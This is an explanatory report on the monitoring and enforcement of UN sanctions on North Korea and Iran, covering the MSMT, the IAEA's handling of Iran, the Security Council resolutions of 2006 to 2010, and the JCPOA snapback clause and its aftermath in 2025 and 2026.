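In October 2024 eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the Panel's work. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Russia and China do not belong to it, so they cannot delay or edit its reports.

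The MSMT's first report, *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), took up the subject of the Panel's last investigation. Many of its findings rest on information from a single unnamed member government. One such government estimated that Russian ships had carried up to 9 million rounds of ammunition from North Korea in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million over a longer period, although it counted fewer types of ammunition. The quantities are uncertain, but the arms trade is well documented. Conflict Armament Research, another British organisation, examined missile debris in Ukraine and confirmed that North Korea had made the missiles. In April 2025, Russia and North Korea also acknowledged that North Korean troops had gone to fight for Russia.

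The second report, in October 2025, found that North Korean hackers had stolen at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of that year, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The United States later put the total for 2025 at more than $2 billion (Global Sanctions, *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report*, 2026).

MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), published on 16 September, estimated that between 35,600 and 101,280 North Koreans were working in at least 17 countries, nearly all of them in China and Russia. They earned the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025, and it took 80 to 90 per cent of their wages. According to the report, Russia gave workers student visas to disguise them as students, and some were building military drones in Russian factories.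 The Panel's last report had counted about 40 host countries, but the wide range of the new estimate makes it risky to conclude that the number of workers has fallen.

Before publishing, the MSMT notified 35 countries and offered to include any substantive reply. This was sensible for a group made up of the United States and its allies and partners, but it cannot give the MSMT the standing of a UN body. Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says some Council members do not think the team has the same authority as the Panel, and suggests that it admit more members and explain more about how it works. After the September report, North Korea called the MSMT a "ghost group" (Hou, 2026, *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*).

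The MSMT also has a narrower scope. The Panel reported twice a year on the whole range of sanctions, while the MSMT published three reports on separate subjects in its first two years. Its members regard it as a substitute. In a statement of 16 September, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026), they urged the Council to restore the Panel in its old form. The next day Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the equivalent panel for Iran.

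### What the sanctions are worth without the Panel

All ten resolutions still bind every UN member and give governments that want to enforce them a legal basis independent of American policy. On 12 October 2026 the European Union added three people and four entities to its sanctions lists, accusing them of helping North Korea evade or violate UN sanctions. Ten other European countries, including Serbia and Ukraine, aligned themselves with the decision, according to The Brussels Times' *European unity tightens as non-EU nations back sanctions on North Korea* (2026).

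The resolutions do much less to restrain a government that is willing to break them. States must tell the 1718 Committee how much oil they deliver to North Korea, and the deliveries reported for 2024 came to only about 60 per cent of the refined oil cap. The Open Source Centre and the BBC counted 43 visits by North Korean tankers to a Russian oil terminal between March and October that year, and estimated that the tankers had collected more than a million barrels, over twice the cap. The Committee no longer has its own experts to challenge the official figures.

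Sanctioned ships also seem to be taking more risks. A study by a South Korean human rights group and the British research group Data Desk found that they made up to 25 visits to foreign ports in 2025, compared with four in 2019 (AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026)). The end of the Panel probably contributed, but Russia had a separate reason to ignore the sanctions because it needed North Korean weapons. The Panel had never been able to prevent violations. North Korea exceeded the oil cap every year while the Panel was monitoring sanctions, and by April 2026 Grossi estimated that the country had "a few dozen" warheads.

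The Panel was more useful to banks, insurers, port authorities and smaller governments that were willing to comply but could not investigate a ship or a front company themselves. The MSMT can give them much of the same information, but it cannot make the Committee examine its findings. The Committee also still needs Russia and China to consent before it can add anyone to the UN sanctions list.

The Committee has continued to meet its routine obligations with difficulty. At the start of August 2026 it had no chair because Council members could not agree on who should lead the Council's committees that year. In November it amended one entry on its sanctions list, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

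On 28 October the MSMT's members and the European Union called on all states, especially the permanent members, to carry out the resolutions in full (The Korea Herald, *S. Korea, US, partners reaffirm N. Korea denuclearization goal, back sanctions enforcement*, 2026). North Korea replied three days later that sanctions would not affect its position as a nuclear weapons state (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026).

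## Iran from 2003 to 2013: a late referral and six resolutions

Unlike North Korea, Iran stayed in the NPT and kept admitting inspectors to its declared sites. An Iranian exile group exposed its secret facilities in August 2002, but the Board of Governors took three and a half years to report Iran to the Security Council. The Council then adopted six resolutions in less than four years, while Iran's enrichment programme continued to grow.

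### What Iran had hidden

The exile group said Iran was building undeclared nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Governments had been telling the IAEA about suspected secret work since the early 1990s, according to Findlay's 2015 study for the Belfer Center, but this allegation was specific and public enough for the Agency to act on. Iran promised an inspection for October 2002 but postponed it until February 2003. It then admitted that Natanz was a uranium enrichment plant and that Arak would produce heavy water, which certain reactors need. The spent fuel from the reactor Iran planned at Arak would have contained plutonium well suited to weapons.

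Iran argued that it had not yet been obliged to declare Natanz, because its arrangements with the Agency required notice only 180 days before nuclear material entered a new plant. That was a fair defence for not declaring the plant, but it did not cover the uranium that Iran had secretly imported and processed.

In November 2003 ElBaradei told the Board that Iran had made "a deliberate counter effort, that spanned many years" to conceal its work, according to NTI's *Iran and the IAEA*. In his written report he described "breaches" of the safeguards agreement but stated that there was so far "no evidence" linking the undeclared work to a weapons programme. According to the Southeast Missourian's *US envoy criticizes UN agency report as too soft on Iran*, the American ambassador, Kenneth Brill, objected that the right word was "proof", and ElBaradei called the complaint "disingenuous". Findlay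 thinks ElBaradei did mean "proof" and could have left the sentence out.

### Why ElBaradei avoided the word "non-compliance"

The United States wanted ElBaradei to use the term so that the Board would have to report Iran to the Council. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, wrote in his memoirs that he had hoped for a referral as early as June 2003. He had little confidence in the Council but wanted to "check the IAEA/UN box" before doing whatever else might be necessary. The administration was more restrained in public, and a senior State Department official said that month that it was not pushing for a referral, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Ask Nuclear Agency to Rebuke Iran Over Activities*.

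ElBaradei asked the IAEA's lawyers whether he had to use the word "non-compliance". They examined the Statute, the different types of safeguards agreement and the cases of Iraq, North Korea and Romania. They concluded that he could decide whether and when to report non-compliance to the Board, and what to call it. They saw no difference in meaning between "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply". Laura Rockwood, who worked in the legal office, told Findlay that nobody had raised the question before because the Board had generally agreed in the earlier cases that a violation had occurred and that the Council should know.

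The advice is hard to reconcile with the Statute. If the three terms mean the same thing, ElBaradei had reported non-compliance in November 2003, whatever he called it, and the Board had good reason to find Iran in non-compliance. The word mattered only because governments treated "non-compliance" as the trigger for a referral.

ElBaradei said he avoided the term so as not to prejudice the Board. He also avoided it because his reports had failed to prevent the invasion of Iraq and he feared that Iran would leave the NPT, as North Korea had just done, if governments pressed it too hard. According to the Iran Times, he later told The Guardian that his staff went through about 30 drafts of each report because "every word could be used politically". Jenkins, who represented Britain on the Board at the time, wrote for the Arms Control Association that ElBaradei openly opposed a finding in the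 weeks before the Board voted on one in 2005.

If Jenkins is right, ElBaradei did more than leave the decision to the Board. But he still gave governments the facts they needed to decide for themselves. The November 2003 report came with a 14-page technical chronology, and the Board eventually based its finding on the breaches described there.

### The European negotiations

France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) did not want the Board to find Iran in non-compliance in 2003 because they were negotiating with it. On 21 October their foreign ministers reached a deal in Tehran. Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and to sign an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and undeclared sites. In return, the E3 held that the Board could resolve the matter without the Council. In November the Board deplored Iran's breaches but did not find it in non-compliance.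 The United States joined the consensus after securing what PBS (2003) called a "trigger clause", under which the Board would meet immediately if further breaches came to light.

The suspension broke down in 2004, when Iran resumed making and testing centrifuges. A more precise agreement, signed in Paris that November, covered every stage from manufacturing centrifuges to operating them. Iran made it conditional on the E3 not supporting a referral, and signed it the day before ElBaradei circulated his next report to the Board. In August 2005, shortly after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad became president, Iran started converting uranium again into the gas that centrifuges enrich. This ended the suspension that the E3 had been protecting by not supporting a referral.

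Jenkins defends the delay as a deliberate decision that almost every member of the Board supported. The delay had benefits. Iran held back its enrichment work for much of the period, and the additional protocol, which it applied without ratifying, helped inspectors uncover undisclosed activities. But Iran also learned from the delay that it could postpone a vote by making a new offer at the right moment.

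### The votes of September 2005 and February 2006

In September 2005 the E3 proposed to report Iran to the Council at once. China and Russia objected, so the E3 dropped the immediate report but kept the finding of non-compliance. The Board adopted the resolution on 24 September by 22 votes to 1, with Venezuela against and 12 abstentions, including China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa. The text and the leaked votes appear in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards* (2005). In November the Board again put off reporting Iran, while Russia offered Iran a share in an enrichment plant on Russian territory.

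In January 2006 Iran broke the IAEA's seals at Natanz and announced that it would resume centrifuge research. At the end of the month, the E3, the United States, Russia and China met in London and agreed that the Board should report Iran. In return for Russian and Chinese support, the Council would not act until it received ElBaradei's report in March, according to Security Council Report (2006).

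The Board voted on 4 February, with 27 in favour, 3 against (Cuba, Syria and Venezuela) and 5 abstaining. Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen had moved from abstention to support, based on a comparison of the leaked September list with the tally in Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006).

The February resolution did not repeat the word "non-compliance" or cite the article of the Statute that requires a report. It asked ElBaradei to tell the Council which steps the Board required of Iran and to send it the earlier reports and resolutions. ElBaradei (2006) did so in a short covering letter. The resolution's wording let Russia and China say that the case remained with the IAEA.

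Iran still treated the report as a referral. It stopped applying the additional protocol and had the Agency remove cameras and seals that its basic safeguards agreement did not require. On 11 February it fed uranium gas into a centrifuge at Natanz. The report's first effect was therefore to reduce what inspectors could see of Iran's programme just as enrichment began.

### Six resolutions in four years

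That month a State Department official told the Arms Control Association that the United States planned for the Council to issue a statement first, then make the IAEA's demands binding, then impose sanctions on Iran's leaders, and finally adopt tougher measures. The Council broadly followed this order, but more slowly and with milder sanctions than the United States wanted. Its president issued a non-binding statement on 29 March, and the first resolution came four months later.

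| Resolution | For–against–abstaining | Main demands and measures | What Russia and China kept out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 (31 July 2006) | 14–1–0 | Iran to suspend all enrichment and reprocessing by 31 August | An immediate threat of sanctions |
| 1737 (23 December 2006) | 15–0–0 | Suspension extended to heavy-water projects; ban on supplying the nuclear and missile programmes; first asset freezes; a sanctions committee | A binding travel ban; limits on the power reactor Russia was building at Bushehr |
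| 1747 (24 March 2007) | 15–0–0 | Ban on Iranian arms exports; more asset freezes, including on the state-owned Bank Sepah | A binding travel ban; limits on export credits |
| 1803 (3 March 2008) | 14–0–1 | First binding travel ban; wider ban on goods with nuclear uses; call for vigilance towards Iranian banks | Asset freezes on two larger banks |
| 1835 (27 September 2008) | 15–0–0 | Earlier demands repeated | Any new sanctions |
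| 1929 (9 June 2010) | 12–2–1 | Ban on selling Iran most heavy weapons; ban on work on nuclear-capable ballistic missiles; cargo inspections; a Panel of Experts | Sanctions on oil and gas; a full arms embargo |

Qatar cast the only vote against resolution 1696. Its ambassador supported the aim but wanted to wait a few days, because there was fighting in Lebanon and Iran had not yet replied to an offer from the six governments. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006), the offer included help with building light-water reactors, guaranteed supplies of fuel and better trade terms. The British ambassador said the Council would hold off on further action if Iran suspended enrichment.

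Russia and China had commercial reasons to limit the sanctions, but they also wanted to avoid the ambiguity of resolution 1441 on Iraq. Resolution 1696 stated that "further decisions will be required" before the Council took additional measures, and Russia's ambassador told the meeting that this ruled out military action. All four sanctions resolutions also relied on Article 41, which covers only measures that do not involve armed force.

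These limits helped keep the Council united, and so did events in Iran. In March 2007 Iran told the IAEA it would return to the old rule of giving 180 days' notice of new plants, although it had agreed four years earlier to declare them as soon as it decided to build them. The Congressional Research Service points out that Iran's safeguards agreement allows such changes only by mutual consent.

Other developments made it harder to agree on tougher measures. In August 2007 Iran accepted a work plan for answering the Agency's remaining questions, and most were settled by the following June. In November 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had stopped working on nuclear weapons in 2003. Russia's war with Georgia in August 2008 damaged its relations with the West. The next month the Council adopted resolution 1835, which imposed no new sanctions.

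### Why resolution 1929 was the strongest

Two Iranian decisions revived the case for sanctions. In September 2009 Iran acknowledged that it was building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, near Qom. In February 2010 it began enriching uranium to almost 20 per cent, up from less than 5 per cent. Most of the effort of producing weapons-grade uranium goes into the early stages of enrichment, so the higher level brought Iran much closer to material it could use in a bomb.

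The IAEA described Iran's late notice of Fordow as "inconsistent with" its obligations, but the Board made no new finding of non-compliance. It did not need one, since the case was already before the Security Council.

Resolution 1929 received fewer votes than the other five. Lebanon abstained, and Brazil and Turkey voted against it because three weeks earlier they had persuaded Iran to send some of its enriched uranium abroad in exchange for reactor fuel. The United States and its partners thought the deal inadequate because Iran's stockpile had grown since they proposed a similar exchange, and Iran intended to keep enriching to 20 per cent.

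The resolution went further than earlier ones by targeting Iran's armed forces, shipping and banks as well as its nuclear programme. It banned the sale of tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other heavy weapons to Iran, and froze the assets of companies linked to the Revolutionary Guards, the force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. It also called on governments to inspect suspicious cargo and created a panel of experts like the one for North Korea.

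Two passages of Resolution 1929, adopted in June 2010, were more useful to the United States and Europe than its outright bans. The preamble noted a possible connection between Iran's energy revenues and the funding of its nuclear work. Another passage called on governments to refuse financial services if they had reasonable grounds to believe that these could help the programme, and each government could decide what counted as reasonable grounds. Within two months, the United States and the European Union had adopted sanctions on Iran's energy and financial sectors that Russia and China would not have accepted in the Council, and could present them as carrying out the Council's wishes. Russia used the resolution to justify cancelling a sale of S-300 air defence missiles to Iran that September, although the ban on heavy weapons did not clearly cover them.

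### Whether the Council could order Iran to stop enriching

Iran never accepted the Council's right to make its central demand. It argued first that the suspension had been voluntary, so Iran was free to end it. Reed (2006), in *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims*, accepts that this was correct until July 2006, because neither the NPT nor the Statute allows the IAEA to order a state to stop producing nuclear fuel. The Board had called the suspension "non legally binding" in its resolution of September 2005.

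Iran's broader argument relied on Article IV of the NPT, which recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Iran's ambassador told the Council in July 2006 that this right included enrichment. He added that a peaceful programme threatened nobody and that the Council therefore had no legal basis for considering it.

The Council's decisions bind every UN member, and under Article 103 of the Charter this obligation prevails over those in any other treaty. The Council could therefore order Iran to suspend enrichment even if Article IV of the NPT does protect it. Article 39 of the Charter leaves it to the Council to decide whether Iran's programme was a threat to the peace.

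Reed thinks that by adopting resolution 1696, the Council determined that Iran's programme was a threat to the peace. The resolution mentions "proliferation risks" and cites Article 40, which allows provisional measures, but it does not state that the programme was such a threat. Iran could fairly object to this omission. But the Council had the stronger legal case, because Article 40 belongs to Chapter VII, and the fourteen governments that voted to use it must be taken to have found at least a threat.

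The Council's demand strengthened Iran's political argument. The Board's finding concerned nuclear material and facilities that Iran had concealed, and the September 2005 resolution acknowledged "good progress" in correcting those breaches. The Council was asking for something the safeguards agreement did not require, so Iran could have met every obligation in that agreement and still have violated the Council's resolutions. This allowed Iran to present the dispute as one about its rights rather than its record of concealment.

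The six governments answered, reasonably, that a state that had hidden parts of its programme for years could not expect others to trust it with technology that can also make material for bombs. They described the suspension as temporary, and the Council continued to acknowledge Iran's rights under Article IV. But they never agreed on what Iran would have to do before it could resume enrichment, so Iran had reason to suspect that the suspension would become permanent.

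### What the IAEA reported while Iran kept enriching

The Council asked the Director General to report on whether Iran had suspended enrichment. Findlay calls this task "pointless", since Iran had indicated from the start that it would never accept the demand. Governments learned little from the reports that Iran was not announcing itself. The reporting did have a procedural use, because resolution 1696 made ElBaradei's report of 31 August the test of whether the Council would move on to sanctions. Inspectors also had to count centrifuges and weigh uranium under the safeguards agreement anyway. But the task damaged the Agency's standing in Iran, which could now portray the inspectors as enforcing the Council's demands as well as checking Iran's declarations.

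The IAEA's reports show how little the resolutions slowed the programme. In February 2006 Iran was testing ten linked centrifuges. By November 2007, after two rounds of sanctions, it was running nearly 3,000 at Natanz. Shortly before the Council adopted resolution 1929 in June 2010, Iran had installed about 8,500 centrifuges there and was running about 3,900 of them, and it had produced about 2,400 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas. By November 2013 it had about 19,000 centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow, roughly half of them running. It had produced more than 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched gas and about 410 kilograms enriched to nearly 20 per cent.

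These totals show that Iran disobeyed the Council's main demand for more than seven years. The sanctions may still have had an effect, since Iran might have expanded faster without them.

From 2006 the IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran's declared nuclear material was accounted for, but said it could not give "credible assurance" that there was no undeclared material. Iran complained that the IAEA did not use this wording for other countries. Yukiya Amano, the Japanese diplomat who succeeded ElBaradei in December 2009, refused to change it. In November 2011 he published a 14-page annex on suspected weapons research, including work on detonators and on fitting a warhead to a missile, and described the information behind it as "overall, credible". Iran said it had never worked on nuclear weapons and questioned whether some of the evidence was authentic. Amano was blunter than ElBaradei but,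 like him, did not use the word "non-compliance".

Between January 2012 and May 2013, the IAEA and Iran met ten times to discuss these questions without settling them. In June 2013 Iranians elected as president Hassan Rouhani, who had negotiated the 2003 suspension with the E3. His government moved quickly to resume serious talks. On 11 November Iran and the IAEA signed a new framework for cooperation. On 24 November Iran and the six governments agreed an interim deal, the Joint Plan of Action, to limit Iran's nuclear programme while they negotiated what became the JCPOA. Iran would stop enriching to 20 per cent but could continue to enrich up to 5 per cent, although the Council had told it in all six resolutions to stop enriching.

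## The snapback clause: restoring sanctions without a new vote

In July 2015 the Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions on Iran as part of a new nuclear deal. Its resolution included a snapback clause, which let the other parties to the deal restore the sanctions without facing a veto from any permanent member. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the clause in 2025. Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned, and they have since prevented the Council from supervising the sanctions.

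### Limits in exchange for relief

Iran concluded the JCPOA on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Council endorsed it unanimously six days later, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The text of the deal is annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* (2015). Iran's main commitments were:

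- to keep no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type for enrichment at Natanz for ten years, down from about 19,000 at Natanz and Fordow in 2013;
- to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas, and do no enrichment at Fordow;
- to rebuild the Arak reactor so that it could not make weapons-grade plutonium, and send its spent fuel abroad;
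- to apply the additional protocol again, and let the IAEA monitor centrifuge parts for 20 years and uranium ore concentrate for 25.

In return, the Council's six resolutions would end once the IAEA confirmed that Iran had taken the first agreed steps. The European Union and the United States would lift their own nuclear-related sanctions on Iranian oil, banking and shipping at the same time. Both happened in January 2016, though some UN restrictions on arms and missiles stayed in place for several more years. Resolution 2231 would expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, and the Council would then close its file on Iran's nuclear programme.

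The governments lifting the sanctions risked being unable to restore them if Iran broke the deal. The Council would ordinarily need a new resolution to do so, and Russia or China could veto it.

### How the clause works

Paragraphs 10 to 13 of resolution 2231 set out the procedure.

1. A party with a complaint starts with the deal's own dispute process, which paragraph 10 "encourages" the parties to use. A Joint Commission of all the parties has 15 days to settle the matter. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both then have another 15 days, and the commission has a final five days to consider the board's opinion.
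2. If the complaint remains unresolved, the party may notify the Security Council of what it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal.
3. Within 30 days of the notification, the Council must vote on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
4. If the Council does not adopt the draft, the six old resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decides otherwise. The complaining party can stop the process before then by telling the Council that the parties have resolved the issue.

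The Council normally needs a resolution to impose sanctions, and a veto protects the state facing them. The snapback clause in resolution 2231 instead requires a resolution to continue sanctions relief, so vetoing it brings the sanctions back.

| Draft resolution | Example of a vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Impose new sanctions | 13 in favour; Russia and China against | The draft fails and there are no sanctions |
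| Keep sanctions lifted | 14 in favour; France against | The draft fails and sanctions return |
| Keep sanctions lifted | 8 in favour; 7 abstain | The draft fails and sanctions return |
| Keep sanctions lifted | 9 in favour; 6 abstain | The Council adopts the draft and relief continues |

In the second example, Russia cannot keep the sanctions relief in place with its own vote, because France's veto defeats the draft whether Russia votes for or against it. To preserve the relief, Russia would have to win nine votes for the draft and persuade France, the United Kingdom and the United States not to vote against it.

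The complaining government can start snapback without proving its case to anyone or obtaining a finding of non-compliance from the IAEA Board, although resolution 2231 asked the Director General to report any concern about the deal to the Board and the Council. Snapback therefore avoids delay at the Board as well as a veto in the Council, but it can be started on one government's judgement alone.

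Russia and China probably accepted the clause because it applied to one country and would expire in ten years. Under paragraph 27, the JCPOA's provisions set no precedent for any other state, and paragraph 14 exempts contracts that companies had already signed under the deal. Polyanskiy (2025) recalls in *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i*, a statement of Russia's legal position, that the negotiators added the clause in the final stage of the talks. Russia took Iran's consent as evidence that Iran did not intend to break its commitments.

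The clause could only restore all six resolutions at once, including the order to stop enriching uranium, which the JCPOA had replaced with limits on enrichment. Paragraph 13 recorded Iran's warning that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out the deal. The clause was therefore more useful as a threat than as a punishment for small breaches.

### The American attempt of 2020

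President Donald Trump took the United States out of the JCPOA in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later.

In August 2020 the Trump administration asked the Council to extend the UN arms embargo on Iran, which was due to expire that October. Only the Dominican Republic joined the United States in voting for the draft. Six days later, on 20 August, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance and declared that the 30 days had begun.

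The American lawyers relied on paragraph 10 of resolution 2231, which names the United States among the "JCPOA participants". Nothing in the resolution removes a government from the list if it leaves the deal. The text gave their argument some support, but the Trump administration had itself announced in 2018 that it was ending American participation, and it was asking to enforce a deal it had stopped carrying out.

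Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom, rejected the notification. The Council's president declined to act on it, so members never voted on a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. The United States declared on 19 September that the sanctions had returned, but hardly any other government enforced them. The UN Secretary-General said he could not act while the legal position was uncertain, and the Biden administration withdrew the American claim in February 2021.

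This attempt failed without a veto. Snapback is automatic only after a valid notification, and resolution 2231 does not specify who decides whether a notification is valid.

### The European notification of 2025

The E3 had not left the deal, so the objection to the American attempt did not apply to them. They had until 18 October 2025 to use the clause, which would expire that day with the rest of resolution 2231. By the summer Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far above the JCPOA limit. It had also suspended cooperation with the IAEA after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June.

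The E3 started the 30-day process on 28 August, as The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025) reports. It would therefore end before Russia took over the Council's monthly presidency in October. The E3 offered to extend resolution 2231, and the sanctions relief with it, if Iran resumed cooperation with the inspectors, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious negotiations.

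South Korea, the Council's president for September, submitted the required draft. On 19 September four members (Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia) voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft was five votes short of the nine it needed, so it would have failed even if the three Western permanent members had not voted against it. The clause still decided the outcome, because Russia or China could have vetoed a new resolution to impose the same sanctions.

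Eight days remained to reach a compromise. Iran pointed to an agreement it had signed with the IAEA in Cairo on 9 September, which Grossi said covered all its nuclear facilities, including those that had been bombed. He did not say when inspections would begin (Mishra, 2025, *UN sanctions on Iran set to return after Security Council vote*).

Russia and China proposed extending resolution 2231 for six months, to 18 April 2026. Their draft failed on 26 September by the same margin, 4 to 9 with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records the arguments. Russia said that Iran had made serious progress on the European conditions. France replied that Iran had taken no concrete steps and would not disclose where its highly enriched uranium was. Slovenia wanted any extension to have precise conditions, and Sierra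 Leone wanted steps with dates.

The sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time at the end of 27 September. It was still evening in New York, so some governments give the date as 27 September and others as 28 September.

The E3 had now used their main leverage. Until the deadline they could offer Iran a delay in exchange for inspections, but afterwards only a new Council resolution could lift the sanctions. Iran's foreign minister soon said that the Cairo agreement could no longer serve as the basis for cooperation with the IAEA. Iran had already refused inspectors access before the sanctions returned, and snapback gave it another reason to continue.

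### Whether the sanctions exist in law

Russia, China and Iran say that no snapback took place. They say that the Council ended the old sanctions under resolution 2231, that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025, and that the Council has no sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme left to enforce.

On procedure, they argue that the E3 skipped the dispute process. Russia reads the JCPOA as an inseparable part of resolution 2231 and concludes that a government must complete every stage in paragraph 36 of the deal before notifying the Council. The E3 say they invoked the process in January 2020. Polyanskiy says that the Joint Commission never agreed to activate it and that the parties never settled basic matters such as when the time limits began or how a complaint moved from one stage to the next.

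This argument has some basis in the text. Under paragraph 37 of the JCPOA, a notification should describe the complaining party's good-faith efforts to exhaust the dispute process. The E3 were also relying on a complaint more than five years old, made before Iran had enriched any uranium to 60 per cent. But paragraph 36 allows any party to refer a complaint without the Joint Commission's consent. If consent were required, Iran, as a member of the commission, could have blocked every complaint against itself. Resolution 2231 also only "encourages" use of the dispute process but makes the 30-day procedure binding. The British ambassador told the Council that the resolution required only a notification from a participant.

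Russia also argues that a party cannot enforce an agreement it is breaking. The JCPOA required the European Union to lift further sanctions in October 2023, but the E3 kept theirs. Russia adds that after the United States left, the E3 failed to give Iran the economic benefits it was promised, and that Iran was entitled to reduce its own compliance in response.

China and Russia have a reasonable complaint about how the deal broke down, since the United States left while Iran was complying. But France answers the charge against the E3 by arguing that Iran had systematically exceeded the limits since 2019 and turned down proposals to revive the deal in 2021 and 2022. Resolution 2231 also does not require the complaining government to have a perfect record, or make its right to complain depend on who broke the deal first. If it did, a state accused of a breach could nearly always dispute the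 complaint by accusing the other government of one.

The E3 therefore have the stronger legal case, although no court has ruled on it. The UN Secretariat and the IAEA have also treated the resolutions as restored. The Secretariat put the sanctions list and the committee's website back online, which Russia says it had no authority to do. In 2020, by contrast, the Secretary-General took no such steps.

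### What the clause left open to a veto

The snapback clause restored the old resolutions, including those that set up the 1737 Committee, the sanctions committee for Iran, and its Panel of Experts. Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning, but the Committee still decides by consensus, and the Council must renew the panel's mandate by an ordinary resolution, which either country can veto. They could therefore block much of the work of applying the sanctions.

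| Decision | What it requires | What happened by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the sanctions | No new vote in favour | They returned in September 2025, according to the Secretariat |
| Holding a meeting on them | Nine votes, with no veto | The Council voted 11–2–2 in March and again in June 2026 |
| Sending the Committee's report to the Council | Consensus | Russia and China objected in March and June |
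| Appointing a chair | Agreement among Council members | No agreement |
| Appointing the experts | Consensus | China and Russia rejected the candidates |
| Updating the sanctions list | Consensus | China and Russia opposed an American request in April |
| Renewing the panel's mandate | A resolution, subject to veto | Russia and China vetoed it in September |

The United States tried to restart the Committee's reporting in March 2026, when it held the Council's presidency. The Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) describes how the United States put the Committee's 90-day briefing on the month's programme of work, took on the duties of the missing chair and drafted a report. Russia and China blocked both the programme and the report. The United States called the meeting anyway, and on 12 March Russia demanded a vote on the agenda. Eleven members voted for it, Russia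 and China voted against, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. Russia and China could not veto it because the vote was procedural.

Western governments could therefore hold a public debate, but they had no agreed report to discuss. In UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting, the American delegate argued that Russia and China's formal objection to the report showed that the Committee existed. The delegate added that the Committee had approved requests for exemptions from the sanctions, so it was not completely inactive. The delegate mainly accused Russia and China of wanting to continue military trade with Iran, and said that Russia had supplied Iran with attack helicopters early that year, in violation of resolution 1929.

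Members repeated the argument on 9 June, and the vote was again 11 to 2 with 2 abstentions. A second transcript in UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* (2026) records Russia promising not to allow the Committee to adopt "any decisions whatsoever" restricting member states. To get round the deadlock, Liberia asked the Council to have the Secretary-General set up temporary reporting by UN staff, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Such reports would have given governments some information, but the Secretariat would still have had to report on sanctions that two permanent members considered void.

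The dispute also affected other countries' cases. Council members normally agree on the chairs of all their committees together, but they could not do so for 2026 because they disagreed about whether to include the 1737 Committee. Russia accused the European members of holding the whole Council hostage by insisting that it be included. The committee on North Korea was among those left without a chair.

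On 9 September the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Council. *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reports that on 10 September supporters of the sanctions were again pressing to reactivate the Committee, against Russian and Chinese opposition. On 17 September Russia and China vetoed the renewal of the Panel of Experts, whose mandate was due to end on 26 September.

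The veto had little immediate effect because the panel had no members. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Council had gone a full year without agreeing on whom to appoint. The Secretary-General had proposed experts, but Council members never approved them (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026). The Iran panel closed without having investigated anything, whereas the panel on North Korea had published reports for 14 years before Russia closed it.

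The United States said after the vote that it would stop trying to set up the panel and focus on appointing a chair and updating the sanctions list, according to Anadolu Agency. Both steps need Russian and Chinese consent. France said it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions. The Associated Press mentions one possibility, a monitoring team outside the UN like the one that replaced the North Korea panel.

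The General Assembly debated the veto on 1 October. China blamed the deadlock on the American withdrawal from the JCPOA and on "two rounds of strikes against Iran in the midst of negotiations", Global Issues reports. The British ambassador replied that the sanctions were still "binding on every Member State", according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). She acknowledged that the Council would find it harder to do its job without the panel.

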